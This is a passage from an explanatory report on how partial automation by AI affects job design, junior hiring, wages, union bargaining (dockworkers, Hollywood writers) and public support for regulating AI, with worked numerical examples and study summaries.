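| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the worker should do steps 1 and 2 by hand and leave step 3 to the AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. She is far better than the AI at step 2, where getting a correct result from it would take her nearly 12 minutes. If the AI does all three steps instead, each attempt has a 26 percent chance of success, so she makes about four checks of four minutes each, or 15.6 minutes in total. Giving step 2 to the AI saves time overall because she no longer has to do or check step 1.

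So a worker may lose a task that she does better than AI because it lies between tasks that her employer wants to automate. The calculation assumes that she can recognise every failed attempt from the final output, but she might not notice that a well-written report is based on the wrong data.

Automating the tasks that AI does well is less useful when those tasks are scattered through a job. An earlier version of the study compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the research, makes the slides and prepares the examples in one block, so AI could do these tasks in a single chain, whereas a tutor does similar tasks between the student's questions.

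The evidence that scattering reduces the use of AI is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found a clear effect in 525 groups of business processes, but in 872 occupations the effect was small and not statistically significant. Chains in those occupations were short, averaging 1.45 steps.

### Where one job ends and the next begins

In the longer run a firm can also move the boundaries between people's jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that the cost of a job is

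(total skill the job requires) × (total working time + time to hand the work on)

A broad job is expensive because the firm pays for all of the worker's skills even when a task needs only some of them. For example, a university pays a professor her usual rate while she wipes the board. It could hire someone cheaper to do it, but the lecture would have to wait while she found that person and explained what she wanted.

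AI can move the boundaries between jobs in either direction. In another of their examples, a workflow has three tasks, which require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing off the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The first row of the table gives the resulting costs, and the other rows add two hypothetical kinds of AI.

| Situation | Three separate jobs | Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | One job |
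|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18.5 | **18** | 30 |
| AI cuts the skill needed for task 1 from 3 to 1 | **10.5** | 11 | 20 |
| AI cuts the skill and time for task 3 to a tenth | 14.5 | 14.0 | **13.4** |

Combining only tasks 2 and 3 is never the cheapest option. Before AI, the firm combines tasks 1 and 2 because a highly skilled worker would otherwise spend three hours handing over her work. If AI makes task 1 easier, the person doing it costs less, so the firm can afford the handover and splits the job. If AI instead makes task 3 trivial, it is no longer worth employing someone just to do it. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs in general will get broader or narrower.

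Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a similar trade-off, but with a job's pay depending on its hardest task. Adding easy tasks to a job wastes expensive time, while splitting tasks between people makes each worker reconstruct what the last one did. Automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface that lets others easily take over its output. If running the machine requires knowing the case, the worker who knows it may get a wider job instead. AI that only makes that knowledge easier to pass on can change which tasks a job includes without automating any of them.

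This last effect could greatly reduce workers' leverage. When an accountant leaves, part of the firm's loss is the time it takes to hand over her work. If AI keeps a complete record of what she knows about every client, her replacement can catch up sooner. That improves the firm's outside option and weakens her bargaining power, even though she still does every task herself.

Gans also finds that protecting a senior job can eliminate a junior one. Suppose paralegals at a law firm search for precedents that lawyers use to advise clients. The firm buys software to do the searches, and a rule requires a lawyer to supervise it personally. The rule keeps the lawyers' jobs intact, but they now run the searches themselves, which leaves the paralegals with nothing to do. A professional body that protects its members' tasks from automation may therefore also be keeping those tasks from their assistants.

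Jobs can change a lot without the firm gaining much. When a firm has already found the cheapest way to divide tasks among jobs, moving the boundary between jobs slightly hardly changes its costs. In Gans's model, gradual improvements in technology therefore change what people do a lot, while redrawing their jobs saves the firm little. Large changes in job descriptions are thus weak evidence of large productivity gains. In an earlier summary of the paper, Gans also warns that a study that treats the tasks in each job as fixed can get even the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong.

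There is little direct evidence yet that firms are redrawing jobs. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million Chinese job advertisements, finds that advertisements increasingly list technical tasks alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. This is consistent with broader jobs, but the paper cautions that the pattern may just reflect boilerplate. In the United States, human resources executives report that AI has mostly led firms to merge roles and avoid new hires, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

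### AI below the expert, or above her

In many professional firms, juniors deal with routine cases and pass the ones they cannot solve to someone senior. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy, and its purpose is to save the expert's time. Suppose each junior faces ten problems a day, worth $10 each when solved, and needs help with two of them. If each question takes an expert 24 minutes, she can support ten juniors in an eight-hour day. Together they solve 100 problems worth $1,000. If the juniors earn $60 each, $400 is left for the expert.

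Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs put AI into a hierarchy like this. In their model, as Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, the outcome depends on whether AI agents can work alone, as coworkers, or can only advise people. Garicano distinguishes between AI "below" the expert, which does the routine work, and AI "above" less trained workers, which helps them with the hard problems. In the example, these have opposite effects on daily pay:

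| Situation | Each junior | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $60 | $400 |
| AI does a junior's work for $20 a day | At most $20 for this work | $800 |
| AI answers a junior's questions for $10 a day | $90 | At most $100 |

If AI does the routine work, the expert no longer needs the juniors and keeps what the firm used to pay them, minus the cost of the AI. If it answers the hard questions instead, the juniors no longer need the expert, and she can charge ten of them no more in total than the AI would. The table holds the price of solving a problem constant, but if every firm uses the same AI, competition would probably pass much of these gains on to customers.

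*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) describes a model by Ide and Talamàs in which basic AI that works alone displaces juniors into problem-solving roles for which they are less prepared. Existing experts then face more competition, though it poses little threat to the best of them.

Xu and colleagues add the fact that AI makes convincing mistakes, which somebody has to catch. Their model predicts these changes in what firms look for in new juniors:

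| | AI does the work | AI helps the person |
|---|---|---|
| Used for juniors' work | Fewer but more knowledgeable juniors | Less knowledgeable juniors |
| Used for experts' work | Less knowledgeable juniors | Less knowledgeable juniors |

When AI does the juniors' work, the juniors check its output. Juniors who know too little to spot its errors have to keep asking an expert, so the firm requires them to know more. When AI does the experts' work or speeds it up, help is easier to get, so juniors can know less.

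In all four cases, the number of juniors per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. For example, when AI takes over the easy work, a firm needs fewer juniors, but at first it still has about as much hard work for its experts. A firm can therefore go on needing about as many experts for years before it needs only a few.

### What has happened to junior posts?

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and compares how employment changed for workers of different ages.

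| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All workers in the sample | +6% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of young workers' jobs in the exposed ones.

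The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025, by the same calculation. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it for assistance, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is roughly what one would expect if AI is doing work below the expert level.

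Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result by comparing firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Xu and colleagues report that, in this comparison, junior employment at adopting firms fell by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters, again mainly because the firms hired less, while senior employment hardly changed. The comparison doesn't rely on exposure scores, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

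Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín's 2025 study found that after ChatGPT's release, starting pay at exposed firms fell by 6.3 percent for juniors and 5.9 percent for mid-level staff, relative to the least exposed fifth of firms. Senior pay held steady or rose, but the rise is doubtful because the same researchers' later study of exposed jobs found a small, statistically insignificant fall in senior pay.

They also found that the junior share of new positions at exposed firms fell by 4 percent in 2024, while the mid-level share rose by about as much. Azar and colleagues think displaced juniors and faster promotions have crowded the middle ranks, which would explain why mid-level pay fell as hiring grew. That fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction. But new mid-level employees also had less education than before, so firms may have been giving junior work mid-level titles.

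The studies' findings on pay conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted employment but not base pay, whereas Azar and colleagues found large falls in starting pay. Slow changes in established employees' pay cannot fully explain the difference, because many 22- to 25-year-olds are recent hires. The ADP records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used show what firms paid, while many of the salaries in Azar and colleagues' data are estimates.

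### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, had hired freely when rates were low and then cut back. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

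Remote work might also hurt beginners, because they are harder to train at a distance and firms can hire someone abroad for the same work. Controlling for remote work did not remove the gap either. Neither factor easily explains why employment fell where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it for help.

A more serious problem is that the gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education level of each occupation. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But generative AI mostly does the kind of work that graduates do, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

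More and less exposed occupations had also diverged around the pandemic, before generative AI, although by November 2022 the exposed ones were back to about their earlier relative position. The gap is larger in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. AI has probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

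### Where will the next experts come from?

Juniors' routine work has traditionally covered the cost of training them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this work justified many entry-level posts. Suppose a junior's routine work is worth $50,000 a year, she earns $40,000, and senior colleagues spend $10,000 worth of time teaching her. The firm breaks even. If AI can now do the same work for $20,000, her work is worth no more than that to the firm. The firm would lose $30,000 a year by hiring her at the same salary, and would break even only if she accepted $10,000.

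A firm might accept a loss on a junior to have an expert later, but once she is trained, a rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her more pay. Each firm would therefore rather let others do the training, and all of them might stop hiring juniors even if they will all need experts in ten years.

It is an open question whether juniors need the routine work to learn. Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides, asks if people can develop judgement without the "grunt work" that AI increasingly does for them. *Workflows and Automation* presents a model in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that AI could do because they need the practice for tasks that it can't. But people can also learn well from AI. The support agents who still worked faster during software outages had learned from its suggestions, though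 they were already in the job.

Even a large cut in junior hiring would reduce the number of experts slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, who each work for 30 years after five years as a junior. About 33 retire every year and 33 juniors replace them. If firms hire 19 percent fewer juniors from now on, nothing changes for the first five years:

| Years after the cut | Experts |
|---|---|
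| 5 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 937 |
| 25 | 873 |
| 35 | 810 |

Firms could delay the decline further by promoting a larger share of their juniors, if many used to leave before becoming experts. They could also raise pay to keep experts from retiring.

If AI still cannot do the experts' work by then, the experts who remain will have a lot of leverage, because their own firms will have no juniors ready to replace them. Their position would be strongest if AI did most of the work but still made mistakes that only someone with long experience could catch. Today's juniors would share in this leverage only if they were hired and trained.

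But AI could change a lot in 15 years, and a firm that stops training juniors may be betting that it will need few experts by then. If the firm is right, AI will be answering the hard questions too, and experts won't have much bargaining power even if they are scarce. If it is wrong, it can't quickly fix the shortage, because new juniors will need years of practice.

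## Can unions turn the remaining human tasks into leverage?

Workers who do a firm's bottleneck tasks have more leverage if they bargain together, because the firm cannot replace all of them at once. But the more a union raises pay, the stronger the employer's incentive to do without its members. How many jobs are lost when pay rises depends on conditions that economists call the Hicks–Marshall rules.

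### The Hicks–Marshall rules

Employers want labour because customers want what it produces. The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out from this that a pay rise costs fewer jobs if

- employers cannot easily replace the workers with machines or other people,
- customers keep buying the product when its price rises,
- substitutes for the workers get more expensive as employers buy more of them, and
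- the workers' pay is a small part of the product's cost.

The last rule matters most for partial automation. If employers have no substitute for labour, a 10 percent pay rise increases a product's cost by 5 percent when labour is half of the cost, but by only 1 percent when labour is a tenth. Marshall's example was plasterers, whose wages are a small part of the price of a house but whose work is needed to finish it. A small group that does essential work can therefore press for higher pay. Automation can create such a group by taking over most of the work on a product and leaving a few tasks to people.

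Hicks showed that the last rule fails if employers have a ready substitute for the workers. When machines are available at a fixed price, the percentage of jobs lost for each 1 percent rise in pay is

s × η + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is labour's share of the cost, η is how strongly customers respond to the price, and σ is how readily employers replace people with machines. With η at 1, a 10 percent pay rise has these effects on employment:

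| How readily employers can replace workers (σ) | Labour is half of the cost | Labour is a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5% | −1% |
| 1 | −10% | −10% |
| 2 | −15% | −19% |

In the bottom row, the small group does worse because a slight increase in machine use is enough to replace much of it. A small share of costs helps workers only if σ is lower than η.

Machines also weaken strikes, because a strike costs an employer less if machines can keep production going (Balcázar 2022, *Unions and robots*). So a union whose members do the last human tasks has to worry about how soon those tasks will be automated too. It can accept the machines in return for concessions while its consent is still worth something, or it can use its contract to keep them out, and American dockworkers have done both.

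### What the West Coast dockworkers sold

Dockworkers fit the rules well. A ship's cargo is worth little to its owner until somebody unloads it, and unloading is cheap compared with the goods. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, puts the labour cost of handling a ton of cargo in 1960 at $4.94, far less than the price of a ton of coffee.

The West Coast union had used this leverage to win rules about how its members worked. Crews in the ship's hold normally had eight workers, and often four rested while the other four worked. A sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Dockworkers had to set cargo down on the dock and restack it, even if it arrived ready to load. Some of these rules prevented injuries, and others mostly created work.

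In the late 1950s the union's leaders concluded that they could not hold off machinery forever. In October 1960 they signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the exchange:

| Workers gave up | Workers received |
|---|---|
| Crews of eight in the hold, if machines did the handling (the minimum became four) | A ban on layoffs due to automation |
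| The 2,100-pound limit, wherever the method of work had changed | Minimum weekly earnings if mechanisation reduced their hours |
| Rehandling of cargo on the dock | Money for early retirement, disability and death benefits |
| The power to block labour-saving machinery | Protection against individual speed-up and unsafe work |

Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers paid $29 million into a benefits fund over the life of the deal. The deal also protected employers. The earnings guarantee did not apply if hours fell because trade was slow, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. If the union stopped work in breach of the deal, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's contribution.

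The employers did very well out of this. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million by 1966, so the fund gave workers roughly one dollar for every seven saved. But the workers who stayed also earned much more over the longer run, as Keesling's figures show:

| West Coast docks | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled | 19.9 million tons | 56.5 million tons |
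| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 12.0 million |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $3.31 |

Consumer prices roughly doubled in those years, so the hourly cost of labour rose by more than 80 percent in real terms. Hours of work halved even though cargo nearly tripled. Keesling calculates that employers would have paid nearly $4.1 billion more if productivity had stayed at its 1960 level. This figure overstates what the agreement saved, because shipping containers would probably have spread without it and shippers would have sent less cargo at the higher cost.

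A trade boom, partly due to the Vietnam War, meant the earnings guarantee was hardly needed at first. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left over, and the union gave each of the 10,000 full-time dockworkers $1,200. The next contract dropped the guarantee in favour of larger retirement bonuses. Workers won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week only after a 134-day strike in 1971–72, which was partly about who would handle containers. They also got 34.3 percent more in pay and benefits over 17 months, although Carlsson thinks the final deal was not much different from what employers had offered before the strike.

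### Who was left out?

The fund's guarantees covered only "fully registered" dockworkers. Below them were the "B men", who worked regularly but had fewer rights, and casual workers hired by the day. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, writes that B men paid union dues but could not vote, and got the heaviest and dirtiest jobs that full members had turned down. The cargo they moved helped pay for the fund, but neither they nor men who became full members after 1960 could share in it.

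In 1963 the union and the employers together expelled 82 B men from the docks, over 80 percent of them Black. Weir says the expulsions followed secret trials in which the men never learned the charges. The historian Lim describes a 17-year legal battle against both the union and the employers.

Weir, a fierce critic of the union's leaders, blames the agreement for a 20 percent rise in the accident rate in its first year, though one year's change is weak evidence. Many full members were unhappy too. Over a third voted against the original deal, and 42 percent voted against its renewal in 1966. The longshoreman and writer Eric Hoffer said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that earlier workers had handed on to them. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, who took part in the negotiations, was more positive. Air Freight News quotes him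 as saying that dockworkers mostly accepted the new technology, partly because it made the work easier, and that their setback was temporary.

Unions in other industries have also protected their current members at the expense of outsiders. *Unions and Automation Risk*, a study of individual workplaces, finds that automation can lead firms to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but not where there is a union. A German telecommunications union negotiated an agreement that automation would reduce subcontracting before it affected employees, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*. Under that agreement, the subcontractors' workers lose their jobs first.

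### Why the East Coast union kept machines out

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association. In October 2024 they went on strike for three days, their first coastwide strike since 1977. They went back to work after employers agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, but the two sides still had to agree on automation by 15 January 2025.

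Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* sets out what they agreed:

- Employers still cannot install equipment that works with no human involvement.
- Any other new technology needs the union's agreement or an arbitrator's decision.
- For each semi-automated crane, including those already in use, employers must add one job.

The contract also bars AI from clerical work and forbids remote control of the cranes that unload ships, as FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it, according to Fortune (2025).

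In the Hicks–Marshall formula, such terms keep σ low, though not at zero, by making it harder for employers to replace people. One operator can watch several semi-automated cranes by video, so even with the extra job a port needs fewer people than before. In New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance, which requires different skills. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has.

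A union could accept the machines in return for a share of the savings, as the West Coast union did. Suppose new cranes would save employers $100 million a year but weaken strikes so much that dockworkers' pay would later fall by $40 million a year. Both sides would gain if employers paid the workers $70 million a year in compensation. But once the cranes are running, the union has less power to make employers keep paying.

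The dockworkers have some reason to worry about this. Since 1960, East Coast shippers have paid them a royalty on container cargo to make up for lost work. As trade grew, employers set a tonnage limit and kept half of the royalties above it. Workers got the full royalty back only in the deal that followed the 2024 strike. On the West Coast, the union accepted new technology in 2002 and employers' right to automate in 2008, according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2019). S&P Global reports that the union had little success when it tried to make up for those concessions in 2023.

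Employers object that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). They have a point about efficiency. Higher pay transfers money from shippers and their customers to dockworkers, but an unnecessary job occupies someone who could do useful work elsewhere. But Labor Notes says that employers want automation partly to blunt the effect of strikes, and a crane bought for that reason may not make the port more efficient.

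Strikes also hurt people who have no part in the dispute. The dockworkers' three-day strike in October 2024 caused a surge in shipping prices and backlogs at 36 ports, according to *Strike Averted* (2025), an update from the law firm Husch Blackwell. The cost of the dockworkers' raise is harder for consumers to notice because it is spread over so many goods, which is also why the union could get the raise.

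### How Hollywood writers protected the price of a script

When screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, they feared that studios would have AI write first drafts and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less than writing an original script (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). Revising might still require a skilled writer, but the studio would pay the lower rate for it.

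The contract that ended the strike let studios use AI but removed much of the reason to use it this way. The Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the terms:

| What the terms protect | How |
|---|---|
| Credit | AI cannot count as a writer, and unpublished AI text cannot count as source material |
| Pay | A writer who gets an AI-generated screenplay to work on counts as its first writer, so the studio cannot pay only a rewrite fee |
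| Control of use | A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and must say if material it hands over includes AI text |

These terms set a price for the whole set of tasks, even if AI does some of them. A studio that uses AI for the first draft saves little on the writer's minimum pay. It might still save money by hiring fewer writers, which the AI terms do not prevent.

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned (Fortune, 2023). The guild only reserved the right to argue that this was illegal. In the 2026 negotiations, it asked for payment whenever studios license members' scripts for AI training. John August, one of its negotiators, compared this to the share writers already get when studios reuse their work (The A.V. Club, *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*).

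The guild's new contract doesn't guarantee payment when a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The studio must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including pay for writers. People familiar with the talks told TheWrap (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*) that studios didn't want to set a price because none of them was about to sign such a deal. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended when OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator.

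The writers' main gain was money for their health plan, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. In return they accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three, so the AI terms will stay in force until May 2030, however good AI gets at writing scripts. Most minimum rates will rise 10.5 percent in total over the four years. Writers will also pay higher premiums, and will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the plan, up from $46,759, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. The Ankler (2026) wrote that AI "largely got a pass" and reported concerns that the deal squeezed out lower-earning writers. Still, 90 percent voted for it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

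Writers probably had less leverage than in 2023 because studios were making fewer films and shows. That left more writers looking for work, and a studio with fewer productions has less to lose from a strike. Contract terms on AI only help writers who are hired.

Actors and directors negotiated their own terms. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, reports in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) that producers must now bargain before giving an AI-generated performer a role that a person would otherwise play. Directors got an employer-funded training programme.

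### Union contracts in other industries

Some American unions have also won limits on electronic surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which it published in November 2026 with partners including the research arm of the main American union federation. The institute argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to act on this knowledge. It wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions and penalise employers who illegally obstruct them. (Laws that regulate workplace AI directly are a separate matter.)

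There is less evidence on how well such contract terms work. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed unionised workers about their experience with these terms. Such a survey can show whether members know about their rights and use them, but not how employers would have treated the same workers without a union, because it includes no non-union workers.

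The terms also differ in how they affect bargaining power. A limit on surveillance, such as the German telecommunications agreement's restriction on managers' access to individual performance data, can make a job more pleasant without making the worker harder to replace. But it might help indirectly if it stops the employer from recording how she works and using the record to train her replacement.

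### Few unions where AI matters most

Most workers whose tasks generative AI can do have no union to negotiate for them. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "great mismatch". Unions represent only 1 percent of workers in finance, one of the most exposed industries. In 2023 union membership was 6 percent in the private sector and 32.5 percent in government. Education is the main exception, with medium exposure and far more union members.

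Hollywood's writers are therefore a hard example to copy, because they had an established union and one contract with all the major studios. A bookkeeper at a small firm would first have to persuade her colleagues to form a union, and then bargain with an employer whose competitors aren't unionised. If her employer raises pay and its competitors don't, customers can switch to the cheaper firms, so η is high. Kinder and colleagues suggest bargaining for whole industries at once, which would reduce this problem. They also think that AI's threat to well-paid professions could bring in people who never saw a reason to organise.

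Balcázar gives a reason to doubt that unions will turn the remaining tasks into leverage. Unions tend to narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. If machines make skilled workers more productive, those workers could earn more on their own and have less to gain from joining. To test this, he compared American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, predicting robot adoption from European data as Byambasuren did. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the number of union members by 2.6 percent. Unionisation fell more where the workforce had become better educated, as his theory predicts. There was no clear effect on public sector unions, whose members do tasks that robots rarely do.

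European evidence points to a different cause. Anelli and co-authors studied 15 West European countries from 2002 to 2018 and also found that robots reduced the share of workers in unions. The share fell because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones, with no clear fall within the industries that adopted robots. IZA World of Labor's *Robots restructuring and union retreat*, a summary of the research, says that workers had not become less interested in collective action. If this explanation is right, generative AI may reduce union membership less than robots did, because it mostly affects industries with few union members.

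Smaller unions also have less political influence. Balcázar used a scorecard from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to measure how often members of Congress voted as unions wanted. One more robot per thousand workers lowered this rate by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in his estimates with the most controls, and by less than one point in those with fewer. These changes are small, but they could make it harder to pass laws such as the PRO Act, which unions want to help them recruit more workers.

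## Does partial automation raise support for regulating AI?

Workers without a union can still vote, and a law can protect a bookkeeper at a small firm as well as a dockworker. Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but nobody has shown that partial automation is the reason. In most experiments, learning about the threat to jobs in general had little or no effect on people's policy views. Seeing AI do their own work may have more effect.

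### Which rules?

People can support one kind of AI regulation and oppose another, because the policies do different things:

| Policy | What it could do for a worker whose job is partly automated | Other reasons to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in hiring and firing | Make unfair dismissal harder, without stopping the firm from replacing her | Privacy, discrimination |
| Rules that a person must do or approve a task | Keep the task in human hands | Safety, better service |
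| Redistribution | Give her more to live on if she loses the job | Poverty, inequality |
| Safety rules for advanced AI | Little, unless they delay better AI | Fear of disasters or misuse |
| Curbs on data centres | Little, unless they make AI much more expensive | Electricity bills, water, noise |

A rule that only a qualified accountant may sign a tax return makes the accountant harder to replace, which lowers the firm's outside option in the bargaining formula. More generous unemployment benefits should raise the accountant's outside option, though the Austrian reforms suggest this would hardly raise her pay. Safety tests for the most powerful AI models might not change either side's outside option.

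Support for one policy is poor evidence of support for another. Someone might oppose a data centre because she worries it will raise her electricity bill, yet use a chatbot all day at work. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, study support for regulation in areas including privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers.

### Why support could go either way

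Partial automation could widen support for regulation because it affects many workers while leaving most of them employed. If AI eliminates a tenth of a firm's jobs, only a few people lose their work, and they soon go their separate ways. The whole staff has a reason to worry if AI takes over some of everyone's tasks instead, and they still have colleagues, an income and perhaps a union to help them act on that worry.

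But partial automation could also divide people who do the same job. In the earlier example, one lawyer lost pay because of document software and the other gained, so the two are unlikely to campaign together for a ban on it.

Workers might instead hardly react, because slow pay growth is hard to blame on AI. Suppose an analyst would have had raises of 3 percent a year but gets 2 percent. After five years she earns almost 5 percent less than she would have, yet her pay has gone up every year. She can't observe the raises she missed, and a weak economy or a stingy boss would explain the smaller raises just as well as AI would.

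Workers affected by automation might blame trade or immigration instead. *Misattributed blame attitudes toward globalization in the age of automation* uses a national American survey from 2016. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want restrictions on immigration, even after controlling for the usual explanations of these views. This is only a correlation, and jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, in which case these workers were partly right to blame trade.

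### What polls can tell us

In October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, while 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. The total cannot show whether exposure to AI at work makes people think so. Suppose half of adults have exposed jobs and half don't. All of these possibilities give the same total:

| Exposed workers who say "too fast" | Other adults who say "too fast" | All adults |
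|---|---|---|
| 74% | 54% | 64% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 54% | 74% | 64% |

A poll that reported the two groups separately would rule out some of these explanations, but it wouldn't identify the cause. People in exposed jobs tend to have more education and higher pay, and either could affect what they think of AI. A more convincing study would use a staggered rollout, like the one in the customer support study, and ask the same workers about specific policies before and after they got the AI.

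People also have reasons to worry about AI that have nothing to do with their jobs. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults about slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI. Support for these measures was higher among people who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more, and lower among those who trusted AI companies more.

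Surveys elsewhere also find a lot of support for government action. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found strong support for regulation in seven countries. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

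These opinions may not be very firm. Only 24 percent of that group knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction. Although 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, only about 3 percent went to the website and signed one.

### Does the threat to jobs change people's politics?

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments on this before generative AI was in wide use. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary in *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation neither increased support for policies to prepare workers for it nor reduced opposition to globalisation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even when they saw evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs.

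Advances in AI have not clearly changed this. Zhang and Anil Menon later gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

These results make it doubtful that warnings alone will produce a backlash. They don't rule out a backlash by workers who have lost something, such as a raise, because a loss like that affects people more than reading a forecast does.

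In one experiment, however, fear of automation caused a large shift among workers towards wanting higher taxes and more redistribution, according to *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by the researchers reposted on Naked Capitalism. The workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. The experiment concerned workers' perception of their own risk, which may be why it found a larger effect than Zhang did, since people can believe that automation threatens jobs in general and still feel safe in their own.

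Self-interest also mattered in another experiment, but only for some people. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about technology's effect on either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job it described. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. This fits the idea that many workers don't connect AI with their own pay. If so, support could grow as more people learn what AI can do.

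In the experiment closest to partial automation, Anelli and others showed workers a video of a language model doing the core task that people in their occupation do most often. Battiston and colleagues report that the video affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution through taxes and benefits.

Using AI may affect people differently from watching it do their work. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age British adults used generative AI. The users felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. The difference may arise because people see AI as a useful tool when it helps them with a task, but as a competitor when they watch it do their main task. If so, how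 a firm introduces AI could affect its employees' politics.

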